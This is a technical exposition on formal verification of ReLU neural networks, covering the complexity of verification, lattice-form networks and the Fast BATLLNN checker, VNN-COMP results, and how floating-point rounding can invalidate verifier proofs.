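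Their proof for one hidden layer starts with a graph, a set of points in which lines join some of the pairs. Each point has one of k colours. The question is whether one can choose one point of each colour so that lines join all the chosen points to each other. The network has one input per colour, however many points there are. Each point receives a whole number, chosen so that different pairs of points always have different sums. The network then adds up spikes of height 1:

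- For each colour, the output rises by 1 if that colour's input equals the number of one of its points.
- For each pair of colours, the output rises by 1 if the two inputs add up to the sum for two joined points.

Each spike takes three ReLUs. With five colours, there are five contributions from single colours and ten from pairs, so the output reaches 15 if a suitable group exists and stays at or below 14 if not. Checking whether f ≤ 14 on a network with five inputs therefore determines whether a graph of any size contains such a group of five. Under the same hypothesis, no algorithm for all such networks can run in time like 2ⁿ · N³, where the exponent of N does not depend on the number of inputs.

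Verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues encode which variables of a logical formula are true as the digits of one large number. The first layers extract one digit at a time, and later layers check the formula's clauses. Estimating such a network's maximum output to within a fixed factor is also NP-hard. The construction relies on exact arithmetic, but a double-precision number has only about 16 significant digits, too few to encode a long list of variables in one input.

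*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that a little random noise in the weights would not destroy these carefully built examples. Its author acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the paper, so the result needs independent checking.

### Why the worst case does not predict a given query

NP-hardness concerns the whole range of networks and properties, including ones designed to be difficult. It implies that every algorithm is probably slow on some of them, but we can't tell from this which ones, or how long a particular network with 300 units will take to verify.

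The 2017 ACAS Xu results show how far an actual search can be from the worst case. The table lists some of the properties that Reluplex proved. For φ1, φ3 and φ4, the numbers are averages over the networks on which it succeeded.

| Property | Splits per network | Deepest chain of nested splits | Cases in a full search to that depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | 37,131 | 47 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| φ3 | 1,240 | 22 | 4.2 million |
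| φ4 | 570 | 21 | 2.1 million |
| φ6 | 548,496 | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| φ9 | 227,002 | 48 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Each split turns one case into two, so the search for φ6, with 548,496 splits, ends with 548,497 cases. A full search to depth 50 would end with 2⁵⁰ cases, about two billion times as many, and 2³⁰⁰ is 75 orders of magnitude larger than 2⁵⁰. Bound tightening and early contradictions had already ruled out most patterns.

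In the graph construction, ruling out one group of points may reveal little about the next. The units of a trained network are probably more closely related, so fixing some of them narrows the possible totals of many others. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for the small searches. Froese and colleagues note that it is unclear which natural assumptions would make the regions few and easy to list, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. Their one-hidden-layer examples have only a few moderate-sized weights per unit, so small, sparse weights alone do not guarantee a small search.

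### Signs of a hard query

**Number of inputs.** An input counts only if it varies within the property. If a property fixes both speeds in an ACAS Xu encounter, three dimensions remain, and the maximum number of regions for one layer of 64 units falls from 8,303,633 to 43,745. Having few inputs also makes input splitting practical, but the results of Froese and colleagues show that it does not guarantee an easy query, especially for a deep network.

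**Undecided units.** Once a verifier has bounds on every unit's total, it can count the undecided units, which may still be either on or off. Sälzer and Lange's argument about certificates implies that a network with a limited number of ReLUs can be verified in polynomial time. In practice, only the undecided ones matter. With 20 undecided units, there are at most 1,048,576 patterns to check, regardless of the network's size. Each additional undecided unit doubles this maximum. If all the undecided units are in the first layer, the maximum number of regions may be much lower. For example, 40 such units with five inputs allow at most 760,099 regions, compared with 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) patterns.

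These limits can be far too pessimistic. Tjeng and colleagues needed only seconds per image for a classifier with 121 undecided units. The number of undecided units is more useful for comparing queries on similar networks than for predicting how long a query will take.

**Width of the input region.** A wider region leaves more units undecided and makes the bounds looser. Katz and colleagues measured the effect by testing robustness around several inputs to one ACAS Xu network, with every coordinate allowed to change by up to δ. Three of the inputs gave these results:

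| δ | Input A | Input B | Input C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | proved, 57 s | proved, 1 s | proved, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 221 s |
| 0.05 | refuted, 24 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | refuted, 239 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | refuted, 135 s | proved, 863 s | proved, 14,560 s |

Making the box ten times wider in all five dimensions multiplies its volume by 100,000. The proof time rose only about 860 times for input B and 2,400 times for input C, so volume is a poor guide to running time. A user can get a better estimate by timing proofs on a few small boxes of increasing width. Width can also be a poor guide when comparing different properties, since φ9 had a small box but a slow proof.

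The **margin** is the distance between the worst output in the region and the limit in the property. For φ3, it is the smallest amount by which the clear-of-conflict score exceeds the lowest score. A smaller margin requires tighter bounds, which usually means more splits. For the ramp function, interval arithmetic with repeated halving needs 10 pieces to prove f ≤ 1.2, 130 for f ≤ 1.01 and 1,026 for f ≤ 1.001. It can never prove f ≤ 1, the true maximum. If five inputs all need finer cuts, halving the margin could multiply the number of boxes by up to 32. Better bounding methods reduce the number of splits. For the ramp function, well-chosen linear bounds prove even f ≤ 1 with two pieces.

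Input A in the robustness table fits the pattern the theory predicts, though one input is weak evidence. Its advisory changes somewhere between δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.05, so the margin at 0.025 is probably small. The proof took nearly three times as long as for input C and eleven times as long as for input B.

A user can't know the exact margin before the proof, but can estimate it from both sides. A search for counterexamples gives the worst output found, and the true worst output is at least as bad. A quick relaxation gives a bound that the true worst output cannot exceed. If the search comes very close to the limit without crossing it, the query is likely to be slow. If the relaxation is only slightly over the limit, a few splits may finish the proof.

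A false property can be much easier to decide than these signs suggest, because the verifier can stop at the first counterexample. All three refutations for input A were faster than its proof at δ = 0.025, even though their boxes were larger. The solver also matters. Reluplex timed out on φ7, which vibecheck later refuted quickly.

If a query still looks too large, the user can divide the input region into smaller boxes and submit them separately. A "holds" result proves the property for that box, even if others time out. The timeouts show which parts of the region are hard to verify, and the user can divide those boxes further or search them more intensively for counterexamples.

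## Writing a network as maxima of minima: the lattice form

The weights of an ordinary ReLU network do not directly show its linear formulas, and the network may have far too many activation patterns to extract the formulas one by one. A lattice network instead lists all its formulas in its first layer, then selects one by taking minima and maxima.

The name comes from order theory, where a lattice is an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For two numbers, these are the maximum and the minimum. The word does not refer to a grid of points like the one in the ACAS Xu lookup table.

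### The representation theorem

In 1999, Tarela and Martínez proved that minima and maxima are enough to write any continuous piecewise-linear function. Ferlez and Shoukry (2019), in *AReN*, restate the theorem as follows:

f(x) = max over j = 1, …, M of (min over i in s_j of ℓ_i(x)).

Here ℓ₁ to ℓ_N are the local linear functions, the distinct linear formulas that f follows somewhere. Each s_j is a selector set, the group of formulas over which one minimum is taken. In the lattice form, comparing the formulas' values determines which one applies at each point, so the regions don't have to be stated separately, as they do in the usual description of a piecewise-linear function.

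Dividing the input space wherever two formulas have equal values gives regions in which the formulas keep the same order from lowest to highest. Each region gives one group, which contains the formulas that lie on or above f there, including the one that f follows. These regions can be smaller than the linear pieces of f, because a formula used elsewhere may cross f in the middle of a piece.

The ramp function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has the formulas 0, x and 1:

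| Region | Formulas, lowest first | f | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 to 0 | x, 0, 1 | 0 | {0, 1} |
| 0 to 1 | 0, x, 1 | x | {x, 1} |
| 1 to 2 | 0, 1, x | 1 | {x, 1} |

Two regions give the same group, so two groups are enough:

f(x) = max(min(0, 1), min(x, 1)).

At x = −1 the two minima are 0 and −1, so the maximum is 0. At x = 0.5 they are 0 and 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5. At x = 1.5 they are 0 and 1, so the maximum is 1.

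This works for every such function. Each group's lowest formula in its own region is the one that f follows, so the group's minimum equals f there. The maximum would give the wrong value only if that minimum exceeded f somewhere else. To see that this can't happen, take a point p inside the region and any other input q, and draw a straight line between the points of the graph above p and q.

- If f leaves p along this line or below it, the formula that f follows at p is no higher than f at q.
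- If f leaves p above the line, it must come back down to the line by the time it reaches q. The formula it follows on the way down is above f at p, so it belongs to the group, and it is no higher than f at q.

Either way, the group contains a formula that is no higher than f at q, so its minimum is no higher either.

### Building the form from ReLUs

Four ReLUs can compute the maximum of two numbers:

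max(a, b) = ½ [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)].

The first two terms add up to a + b, and the last two to the distance between a and b. Subtracting the last two terms instead of adding them gives the minimum. For longer lists, the network compares the numbers in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one number remains.

A lattice network, also called a two-level lattice (TLL) network, has four parts:

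1. A linear layer computes the N local linear functions.
2. A selection layer copies their values to the M groups. Each row of its weight matrix contains a single 1, and all other entries are 0.
3. M minimum networks, one for each group, each reduce N values to one.
4. A maximum network selects the largest of the M results.

Every minimum network has N input slots, so a group with fewer than N members has to repeat one of them to fill the remaining slots. *AReN* warns against filling those slots with zeros. In the ramp function, an extra 0 would turn min(x, 1) into min(x, 1, 0), and the network would output 0 everywhere.

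If N and M are powers of two, the tournaments need 4(NM − 1) ReLUs, which is 252 for N = M = 8 and 16,380 for N = M = 64. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) reports 256 and 16,384 units for its test networks, four more in each case. A network with several outputs has a separate lattice network for each output, so an ACAS Xu network would need five.

A lattice network is simpler than one would expect from its number of units, because the weights in its minimum and maximum networks never change. A designer chooses only the formulas and the groups. With five inputs, 64 formulas have 384 adjustable numbers, whereas one ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters.

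Still, the lattice form can use more ReLUs than necessary. The ramp function needs two ReLUs in its original form but 12 when written as two minima and a maximum, even without unused slots. The original form is an example of another general representation, which adds and subtracts maxima of linear formulas. *AReN* conjectures that the most compact version of that representation would need fewer maximum units than the lattice form. But the known construction depends on the function's particular formulas, so it is hard to choose a network size before knowing the function, whereas the size of a lattice network can be chosen from bounds on N and M.

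### Designing a controller as a lattice network

This is useful in model predictive control (MPC), where the size of the network can be bounded before the controller is computed. At every step, an MPC controller predicts how the system will respond to possible plans, finds the plan with the lowest cost that respects the limits, carries out that plan's first action and plans again. If the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the limits are linear inequalities, the best first action is a continuous piecewise-linear function of the current state. Each formula in this function corresponds to a set of limits that the best plan just reaches.

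With ρ limits, there are 2^ρ conceivable sets. The AReN algorithm rules out many of them with a condition that does not involve the state, and it uses a SAT solver and linear programs to list the rest. The number of remaining sets is an upper bound on N, and AReN uses it to calculate a network size. For some choice of weights, a network of that size reproduces the MPC controller exactly over any bounded range of states. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find those weights.

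The experiments in *AReN* measured only how long this count takes. The count gave a bound about ten times smaller than 2^ρ, and for a system with 100 state variables it found more than 300,000 regions in under an hour and a half. A network of the corresponding size would be impossible to build, because the paper's formula for the number of groups gives a 390-digit number for 300,000 formulas and 100 state variables. Even that number may be too low, because the formula assumes N cuts through the state space, while up to N(N − 1)/2 pairs of formulas can cross. The controller might need far fewer groups, but *AReN* does not show how many.

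*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) examines how complex a ReLU network must be to guarantee the behaviour of a linear system it controls.

For nonlinear systems, the best controller need not be piecewise-linear, so a lattice network can generally only approximate it. Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, derive a sufficient size without knowing the controller. They assume that some controller meets the requirement with a margin to spare, keeps the system within a bounded region, and has a known limit on how fast its output changes with the state. They also need limits on how fast the system's own dynamics change. They then imagine sampling this controller on a grid and joining the samples with linear pieces. For n state variables, it is enough to have

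N = n! · ⌈w/η + 2⌉ⁿ

formulas, where w is the greatest width of the region, η is the grid spacing and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A larger margin permits a coarser grid and thus a smaller network. If the region is ten grid steps wide, two state variables require 288 formulas and five require about 30 million. The method therefore seems practical only for systems with very few state variables, unless the grid can be very coarse. As with AReN, the guarantee is that suitable weights exist.

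Training a lattice network raises a further problem, because training normally changes weights in small steps, but a formula is either in a group or not. A selection weight between 0 and 1 would blend several formulas into a new one, so the network would no longer choose only among the N formulas in its first layer. A simple option is to fix the groups in advance and train only the formulas.

### Repairing an unsafe controller

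A verifier may find a state from which a mostly safe controller steers into danger. Retraining can remove this fault but introduce another elsewhere. In a lattice network, the formula responsible is easy to identify by evaluating all the formulas at the bad state, finding the lowest in each group and taking the highest of these. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) uses this to look for the smallest repair that changes only the weights and constants of the linear layer and leaves the groups unchanged.

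Suppose the ramp function is a controller that must output at least 1.7 at x = 1.5, where it now outputs 1. The repair must change both formulas in the group {x, 1}. Replacing the active formula, the constant 1, with 1.7 raises the output only to 1.5, because x is now smaller and becomes the active formula. So x must also rise, for example to x + 0.2. The output at x = 1.5 is then 1.7, but the output at x = 0.5 has changed from 0.5 to 0.7.

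Santa Cruz and colleagues handle these difficulties with two convex optimisation problems, a type of problem that standard solvers can handle efficiently:

- **Local repair.** The solver looks for the smallest change to the active formula that makes the next state safe. Limits on the size of the new weights ensure that the system, starting from any state already proved safe, cannot travel far enough to reach danger within the given number of steps.
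- **Global activation.** The solver then adjusts other formulas so that the repaired one is the lowest in its group and every other group contains at least one formula that is no higher.

The constraints are sufficient for a repair but not necessary, so the solver may find no solution even when a repair exists. The limits on the weights are conservative because they are based on how far the system could move in any direction, not on where it would go. A successful repair guarantees a safe next step only from the one bad state being repaired, so neighbouring states need another check. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on a simple model of a four-wheeled car.

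### Converting an existing network

By the representation theorem, every ReLU network has a lattice form, but that form can be very large. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that some deep networks have exponentially many distinct formulas relative to their number of units, and that a lattice network has to store each one separately.

With ten layers, the zigzag network described by Huchette and colleagues has 40 units and 1,048,576 linear pieces, each with its own formula. The lattice form can represent each tooth of the zigzag as the minimum of a rising line and a falling line, then take the maximum over all 524,288 teeth. Even with no unused slots, this takes about 4.2 million ReLUs, because the lattice form has to write out every tooth separately, while a deep network can produce them by reusing the same fold in every layer.

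The lattice form saves space when the same formula applies in many separate places. A function of one input with 100 flat-topped bumps of equal height, separated by stretches where the output is 0, has 401 linear pieces but only 202 formulas, because all the tops share one formula and all the gaps share another. A score that returns to the same few levels in many situations could also benefit. The sloping parts between levels usually need their own formulas, so sharing helps most when there are few sloping parts.

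Converting a deep network to lattice form also takes work. The direct method is to list every activation region of the network and record its formula. With that list, a verifier can already check a property using a few linear programs per region, so converting the network to check one property gains nothing. Conversion makes more sense when the same network needs many checks, as when a verifier follows a controller through many steps. If an approximation is acceptable, a designer could instead train a new lattice network to imitate the old one. This avoids the exponential growth, but any proof then applies only to the new network.

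Ferlez and colleagues do not attempt conversion, but they consider the trade-off "very likely worth the cost" because their tool checks lattice networks hundreds of times faster than general verifiers do. The zigzag shows that the trade-off can't be worthwhile for every deep network, and the paper does not measure it for any trained one.

The published tests described here do not include an ACAS Xu network or a controller in service. *AReN* timed its region count on MPC problems, *Safe-by-Repair* used the car model, and *Fast BATLLNN* used synthetic lattice networks. Whether converting ACAS Xu would be practical depends on how many distinct formulas its networks contain. That number may be far below the limit of about 1.8 × 10³⁸ activation regions, because the networks may have far fewer regions than the limit allows and several regions can share a formula. Training lattice networks directly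 on the ACAS Xu table would avoid the conversion, but a designer would first have to find out how many formulas it takes to reproduce the table's advice.

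## Checking a lattice network

A lattice network with N formulas and M groups outputs the highest of the group minima:

f(x) = max over j = 1, …, M of (min over i in s_j of ℓ_i(x)).

In 2020, Ferlez and Shoukry used this structure in an algorithm that can check any output polytope and runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs. Ferlez and colleagues later built Fast BATLLNN, which needs far less computation but checks only whether each output stays between two limits.

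### Cutting where two formulas are equal

As in the representation theorem, cutting the input space wherever two formulas are equal divides it into regions. Within each region the formulas keep the same order, so the network computes a single formula there. N formulas form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so there are at most that many cuts.

The 2020 algorithm uses these regions as follows:

1. Write down the cut for every pair of formulas.
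2. List the regions by reverse search, as for a network with one hidden layer.
3. In each region, find the lowest formula in every group and then the highest of these. The region's position relative to the cuts already shows which of any two formulas is lower, so this step only looks up comparisons.
4. Solve one LP per output inequality over the part of the region that lies in the input polytope.

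For the ramp function, max(min(0, 1), min(x, 1)), the cuts are at x = 0 and x = 1, so the algorithm solves the same three LPs as for the original network with two ReLUs. It does not need to check the 4,096 conceivable activation patterns of the lattice network's 12 ReLUs.

A network with 64 formulas has 2,016 cuts. With two inputs, they form at most 1 + 2,016 + 2,031,120 = 2,033,137 regions. The true number is slightly lower because the cuts depend on each other. Where ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ and ℓ₂ = ℓ₃, ℓ₁ also equals ℓ₃, so the three cuts meet at one point and form six regions instead of seven. Each of the 41,664 ways to choose three formulas removes one region, which lowers the limit to 1,991,473.

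For a network with n inputs and m outputs, and a property with p output inequalities, the running time is at most proportional to

p · n · mⁿ⁺² · M · N²ⁿ⁺³/n! · T,

where T is the time for one LP. To see where the exponent of N comes from, take a single output. There are about N²/2 cuts, and listing the regions of K cuts takes on the order of Kⁿ⁺¹ LPs, which gives N²ⁿ⁺². Looking up the active formula in a region takes about M · N comparisons, which adds the factor M and one more factor of N.

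The bound multiplies these two terms when adding them would be enough, so it is higher than necessary. But the number of regions alone can grow like N²ⁿ, so doubling N can multiply it by 16 with two inputs and by 1,024 with five. For 64 formulas and five inputs, the upper limit is about 277 trillion regions.

Having several outputs makes the problem even larger, because the algorithm must use the cuts of all outputs at once. A lattice version of an ACAS Xu network with 64 formulas for each of its five scores would have 10,080 cuts and up to 8.7 × 10¹⁷ regions.

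Ferlez and Shoukry tested their algorithm on random networks with two inputs and one output. The time to list the regions grew in step with their number, as the theory predicts. With 64 formulas, a check could still take hundreds or thousands of seconds on 24 processor cores.

### Checking an upper limit

Fast BATLLNN accepts any input polytope, but the output region must be a box, with a lower limit a and an upper limit b for each output. Each limit involves only one output, so the tool can check the limits one at a time.

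The claim f ≤ b fails if f exceeds b somewhere in the input polytope. Since f takes the minimum of the formulas in each group and then the maximum of those minimums, it exceeds b at x exactly when at least one group has all its formulas above b at x.

For one group, this condition is a list of linear inequalities. Together with the inequalities of the input polytope, they form a feasibility problem that an LP solver can decide. Solving M of these problems, one per group, determines whether the claim holds.

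For the ramp function and the claim f ≤ 1.2, there are two:

- The group {0, 1} would need 0 > 1.2 and 1 > 1.2, which is impossible.
- The group {x, 1} would need x > 1.2 and 1 > 1.2, which is also impossible.

The claim therefore holds. If the limit is 0.9 instead, the conditions in the second group are x > 0.9 and 1 > 0.9. Both are true at x = 1.5, so x = 1.5 is a counterexample.

LP solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so Fast BATLLNN first replaces "> b" with "≥ b". If it finds a solution, it looks for a point where every formula in the group is strictly above b, which can take up to N more LPs. The total time is at most proportional to M · N · T.

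Another way to avoid strict inequalities is to maximise a new variable t, subject to t ≤ ℓ_i(x) for every formula in the group. The result is the highest value of the group's minimum, and the largest of the M results is the exact maximum of f. For the ramp function, the two results are 0 and 1, so the maximum is 1.

The number of inputs affects only the size of each LP, so this check takes polynomial time even as the number of inputs grows. This is consistent with the NP-hardness results. Sälzer and Lange encoded 3-SAT problems as upper limits on the output of a network with one hidden layer, but that network is not in lattice form. A fast way to convert every such network to lattice form would also solve 3-SAT quickly, so there probably isn't one.

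### Checking a lower limit

With one input, the graph of each minimum is shaped like a tent, and the graph of f is the upper outline of all the tents. The highest point of the outline is the top of the tallest tent, which is easy to find by checking each tent separately. The lowest point may be in a valley between two tents, so its position depends on how the tents overlap.

The claim f ≥ a fails if f(x) < a for some input x. Since f is the maximum of the groups' minimums, f(x) < a exactly when every group's minimum is below a at x, which means that every group contains at least one formula that is below a at x.

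An LP solver could check, for every choice of one formula from each group, whether all the chosen formulas can be below a at the same point. This would be correct but much too slow, because 64 groups of only two formulas each allow 2⁶⁴ choices, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Fast BATLLNN avoids this because all the groups draw on the same N formulas. It makes one cut for each formula, where ℓ_i(x) = a. Within each region between these cuts, every formula stays either above a or below a. The tool can then check whether each group contains a formula below a. If so, f is below a in the whole region.

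For the ramp function and the claim f ≥ 0.5, the only cut is at x = 0.5, since the other two formulas are constants:

| Region | Formulas below 0.5 | In group {0, 1} | In group {x, 1} | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x < 0.5 | 0 and x | 0 | x | f is below 0.5 |
| x > 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none | f is above 0.5 |

The claim is false, and any x from −2 up to (but not including) 0.5 is a counterexample.

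N cuts form far fewer regions than the N(N − 1)/2 cuts of the 2020 algorithm. The following table gives the largest number of regions or groups that each method may have to examine for a single output with N = M = 64:

| Method | Examines | Two inputs | Five inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 algorithm | regions of 2,016 cuts | 2,033,137 | about 277 trillion |
| Fast BATLLNN, lower limit | regions of 64 cuts | 2,081 | 8,303,633 |
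| Fast BATLLNN, upper limit | groups | 64 | 64 |

Ferlez and colleagues show that the time to check a lower limit is at most a constant multiple of M · Nⁿ⁺³/n! · T. The exponent still grows with the number of inputs, n, but it contains n instead of 2n. Each LP is also smaller, with about N constraints instead of N².

No method can remove the exponent entirely unless 3-SAT has a fast algorithm, because any 3-SAT problem can be written as a check of a lower limit. Let x_k > ½ mean that variable k is true. Then ½ − x_k is below 0 exactly when the variable is true, and x_k − ½ is below 0 exactly when it is false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the group {½ − x₁, x₂ − ½, ½ − x₃}. With one group per clause, f falls below 0 somewhere exactly when the problem has a solution. A problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 200 formulas and 400 groups, but the network has 100 inputs.

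Fast BATLLNN starts in one region, then finds all regions one cut away, then those two cuts away, and so on. Several processors can share the regions at each distance, and the tool can discard earlier regions because the search never returns to them. It stops at the first region that violates the claim, so it may disprove a false claim quickly even if there are millions of regions. To stay within the input polytope, the tool adds the polytope's sides as extra cuts and ignores every region outside them.

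### A discrepancy in the published test

The formal result in the Fast BATLLNN paper agrees with the condition derived above, but the paper describes the test differently when it turns the result into an algorithm. It describes the test in two ways, and the test gives wrong answers on the ramp function under both.

Under the test described in the prose, a region violates the claim if every formula below a belongs to at least one group. For example, the claim f ≥ −0.1 is true because f is never negative. Where x < −0.1, the only formula below −0.1 is x, which belongs to the group {x, 1}. The test would therefore report a violation there, even though the group {0, 1} contains no formula below −0.1.

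The pseudocode reports a violation only if every formula below a belongs to every group. This test fails on the false claim f ≥ 0.5. In both regions, the formula 0 is below 0.5 but does not belong to {x, 1}, so the test finds no violation. The algorithm then declares the claim proved, so a verifier that worked this way would be unsound.

This may only be an error in the write-up, and the program may use the correct test. The paper reports how many properties each tool settled and how fast, but not whether the tools gave the same answers. Comparing the answers would have been a useful check. An implementation should test whether every group contains a formula below a.

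### Which requirements fit

Of the ten ACAS Xu properties, only φ1 limits a single score, by setting an upper bound on the clear-of-conflict (COC) score. It could therefore be checked on a lattice version of the network by solving M feasibility problems, even though both angles may take any value. The other nine compare scores with each other, which a box cannot express.

Ferlez and colleagues suggest that applying box checks adaptively can help with more complicated properties. For example, φ3 requires that COC not have the lowest score. To check this, a user could divide the input region into small parts. If the COC score stays above 0.2 throughout one part and the weak-left score stays below 0.2, φ3 holds in that part. The parts may have to be very small where the two scores are close.

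A user could also check the difference between two scores, which is itself piecewise-linear. But if each score has 64 formulas, the difference can have up to 4,096, and its lattice form may need many groups. The 2020 algorithm can compare scores directly, but this involves many more regions.

### Experiments with Fast BATLLNN

Ferlez and colleagues compared their tool with three general verifiers: nnenum, α,β-CROWN and their own earlier tool, PeregriNN. They tested 240 random lattice networks, 30 for each of eight sizes from N = M = 8 to N = M = 64. Each network had two inputs, both between −2 and 2, and one output. The time limit was 300 seconds per property.

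Each network had one property to verify, an upper or lower limit on its output. To set the limit, the researchers ran the network on 10,000 inputs, doubled the width of the resulting output range and drew a number at random from the wider range. They then chose at random, with equal odds, whether the output had to stay above or below that number.

| Tool | Properties settled | Fast BATLLNN's speed advantage on 4 cores | On 24 cores |
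| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | – | – |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 times | 435 times |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 times | 500 times |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 times | 1,370 times |

Fast BATLLNN took 17 seconds for all 240 properties on four cores, an average of 0.07 seconds each.

The speed ratios depend heavily on the time limit. They are consistent with a comparison of total running times in which each unsettled property counts as 300 seconds. For nnenum, 960 times 17 seconds is about 16,300 seconds, and its 47 unsettled properties would account for 14,100 of them. A shorter limit would have given a smaller ratio and a longer limit probably a larger one, so the number of properties settled is more informative than the exact ratio.

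The experiment favoured Fast BATLLNN in several ways, most importantly in how the other tools received the networks. Most of them could not read a network with separate parallel paths, so the researchers flattened each network into ordinary layers. In this encoding, which they call "highly sub-optimal", every minimum network also receives the values meant for all the others and multiplies the irrelevant ones by zero. Fast BATLLNN worked directly with the formulas and groups, which for N = 64 and two inputs amount to 192 numbers and a list of 64 groups.

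The hardware may also have put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. It runs most of its computation on a GPU when one is available, but the researchers describe a virtual machine with 4 or 24 processor cores and do not mention a GPU. They also found that α,β-CROWN did not benefit from more cores.

The networks were randomly generated, not trained. The generator put each formula into about half of the groups and scaled the formulas so that they tended to cross near the origin. A trained controller might have smaller groups or many formulas that matter only in a small part of the input space, and the experiment did not test how this would affect any of the tools. The networks also had only two inputs, which is an easy case for a method that lists regions.

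Two further experiments tested Fast BATLLNN alone, on 32 cores. In one, N and M stayed at 64 while the number of inputs rose from 1 to 30, with 20 networks for each number. No check reached the 300-second limit. In 30 dimensions, 64 cuts can form about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ regions, too many for the tool to have listed in that time. Checking an upper limit requires no regions, a false claim can end the search early, and a limit far below the network's outputs may leave few cuts inside the input box. The researchers suspect that their generator stops producing harder networks beyond a certain number of inputs.

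In the other experiment, the networks had 15 inputs and between 16 and 512 formulas. This time some checks timed out, and the number of timeouts generally rose with the number of formulas. The networks with 512 formulas were an exception, probably because the researchers ran out of memory when sampling their outputs and reused the ranges from the networks with 256. So with 15 inputs, the polynomial bound does not guarantee an answer within five minutes.

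### The lattice benchmark at VNN-COMP

James Ferlez proposed some of the 240 networks as a VNN-COMP benchmark so that developers could compare specialised and general verifiers. In 2026 the benchmark had 32 instances, with an average time limit of ten minutes. The networks again use a flattened encoding and have from 17,000 to 67 million parameters, many of which are zeros.

Ladner and colleagues report these results:

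| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| CORA, Bright | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| ACT | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| NNV | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| nnenum | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| n2v | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Agate | 6 | 0 | 26 |

The first row gives the four tools' results. SobolBox also returned 32 answers, but its "holds" results are not sound. The last column includes 12 invalid counterexamples for Agate.

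Most tools found all the violations, so they differ mainly in how many of the true properties they proved. n2v, the Python successor to NNV, refuted all 12 false properties but proved none of the 20 true ones.

In the competition, 20 of the 32 properties held, which is more than one would expect from the way Ferlez generated them. A property always fails if its limit is inside the network's output range, and it fails with a limit outside the range if the inequality points the wrong way, so only about a quarter should hold. The benchmark description also mentions a bias towards false properties, but it does not explain why more held than expected.

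α,β-CROWN settled 64 percent of the properties in the 2021 experiment and all of them in 2026. It had a GPU, twice as much time on average, and five more years of development, and its developers could choose settings for this benchmark. An easier selection of networks is unlikely to be the reason, since nnenum fell from 80 percent to 44 percent over the same period despite its longer time limit.

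For lattice networks with two inputs and up to 64 formulas, general verifiers have therefore caught up in the properties they can settle, even with the awkward encoding. They may still be much slower, although the results don't compare them directly with Fast BATLLNN, which did not compete. Fast BATLLNN needed less than a tenth of a second per property on average, while VNN-COMP gives full points for an answer that takes several minutes. This difference would hardly matter for a single check, but it could determine whether a designer can follow a lattice controller through thousands of steps.

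The specialised method checks an upper limit with at most M · (N + 1) small LPs, whatever the number of inputs. Its time to check a lower limit grows polynomially with the size of the network if the number of inputs is fixed. A general verifier that splits ReLUs or input boxes has no comparable guarantee, so its success on these 32 instances does not show how it would perform on a lattice network with five inputs or several hundred formulas.

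## Deciding whether to trust a verifier's answer

A "holds" result can be wrong even when the verification method is sound in theory. The verifier may not account for rounding when a computer runs the network, or its code may contain a bug. Both problems have led well-known verifiers to accept false properties, so anyone who depends on a proof should check it.

### Rounding errors

Many networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. After each addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store. The usual definition of soundness assumes exact arithmetic, so a proof that is correct under that definition may not apply to the network as the computer runs it.

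Here is an extreme example:

g(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, g(x) = x for every x from 0 to 1.2. But just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), the 32-bit format contains only even whole numbers. The computer therefore rounds the sum to 16,777,216 if x is at most 1 and to 16,777,218 if x is larger, so g outputs either 0 or 2. This can mislead a user in two ways:

- The claim "g(x) ≤ 1.5 for x from 0 to 1.2" is true in exact arithmetic, but the running network outputs 2 at x = 1.1.
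- The claim "g(x) ≤ 0.5 for x from 0 to 1" is false in exact arithmetic, but a verifier that uses 32-bit numbers and ignores rounding finds a maximum of 0 and accepts it.

The order of operations also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0, while 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input.

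Trained networks seldom contain such large constants. When a unit adds 50 products and a constant, the rounding error is at most about 0.000003 (51 × 2⁻²⁴) times the sum of the terms' absolute values. Later layers can amplify the error, but it usually matters only if the output is very close to the property's limit.

An attacker can deliberately look for cases where rounding error makes a verifier's answer wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. It also constructs networks that cause an incomplete verifier to return wrong results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) gives a similar demonstration. Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively,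 both in the network and in its own calculations.

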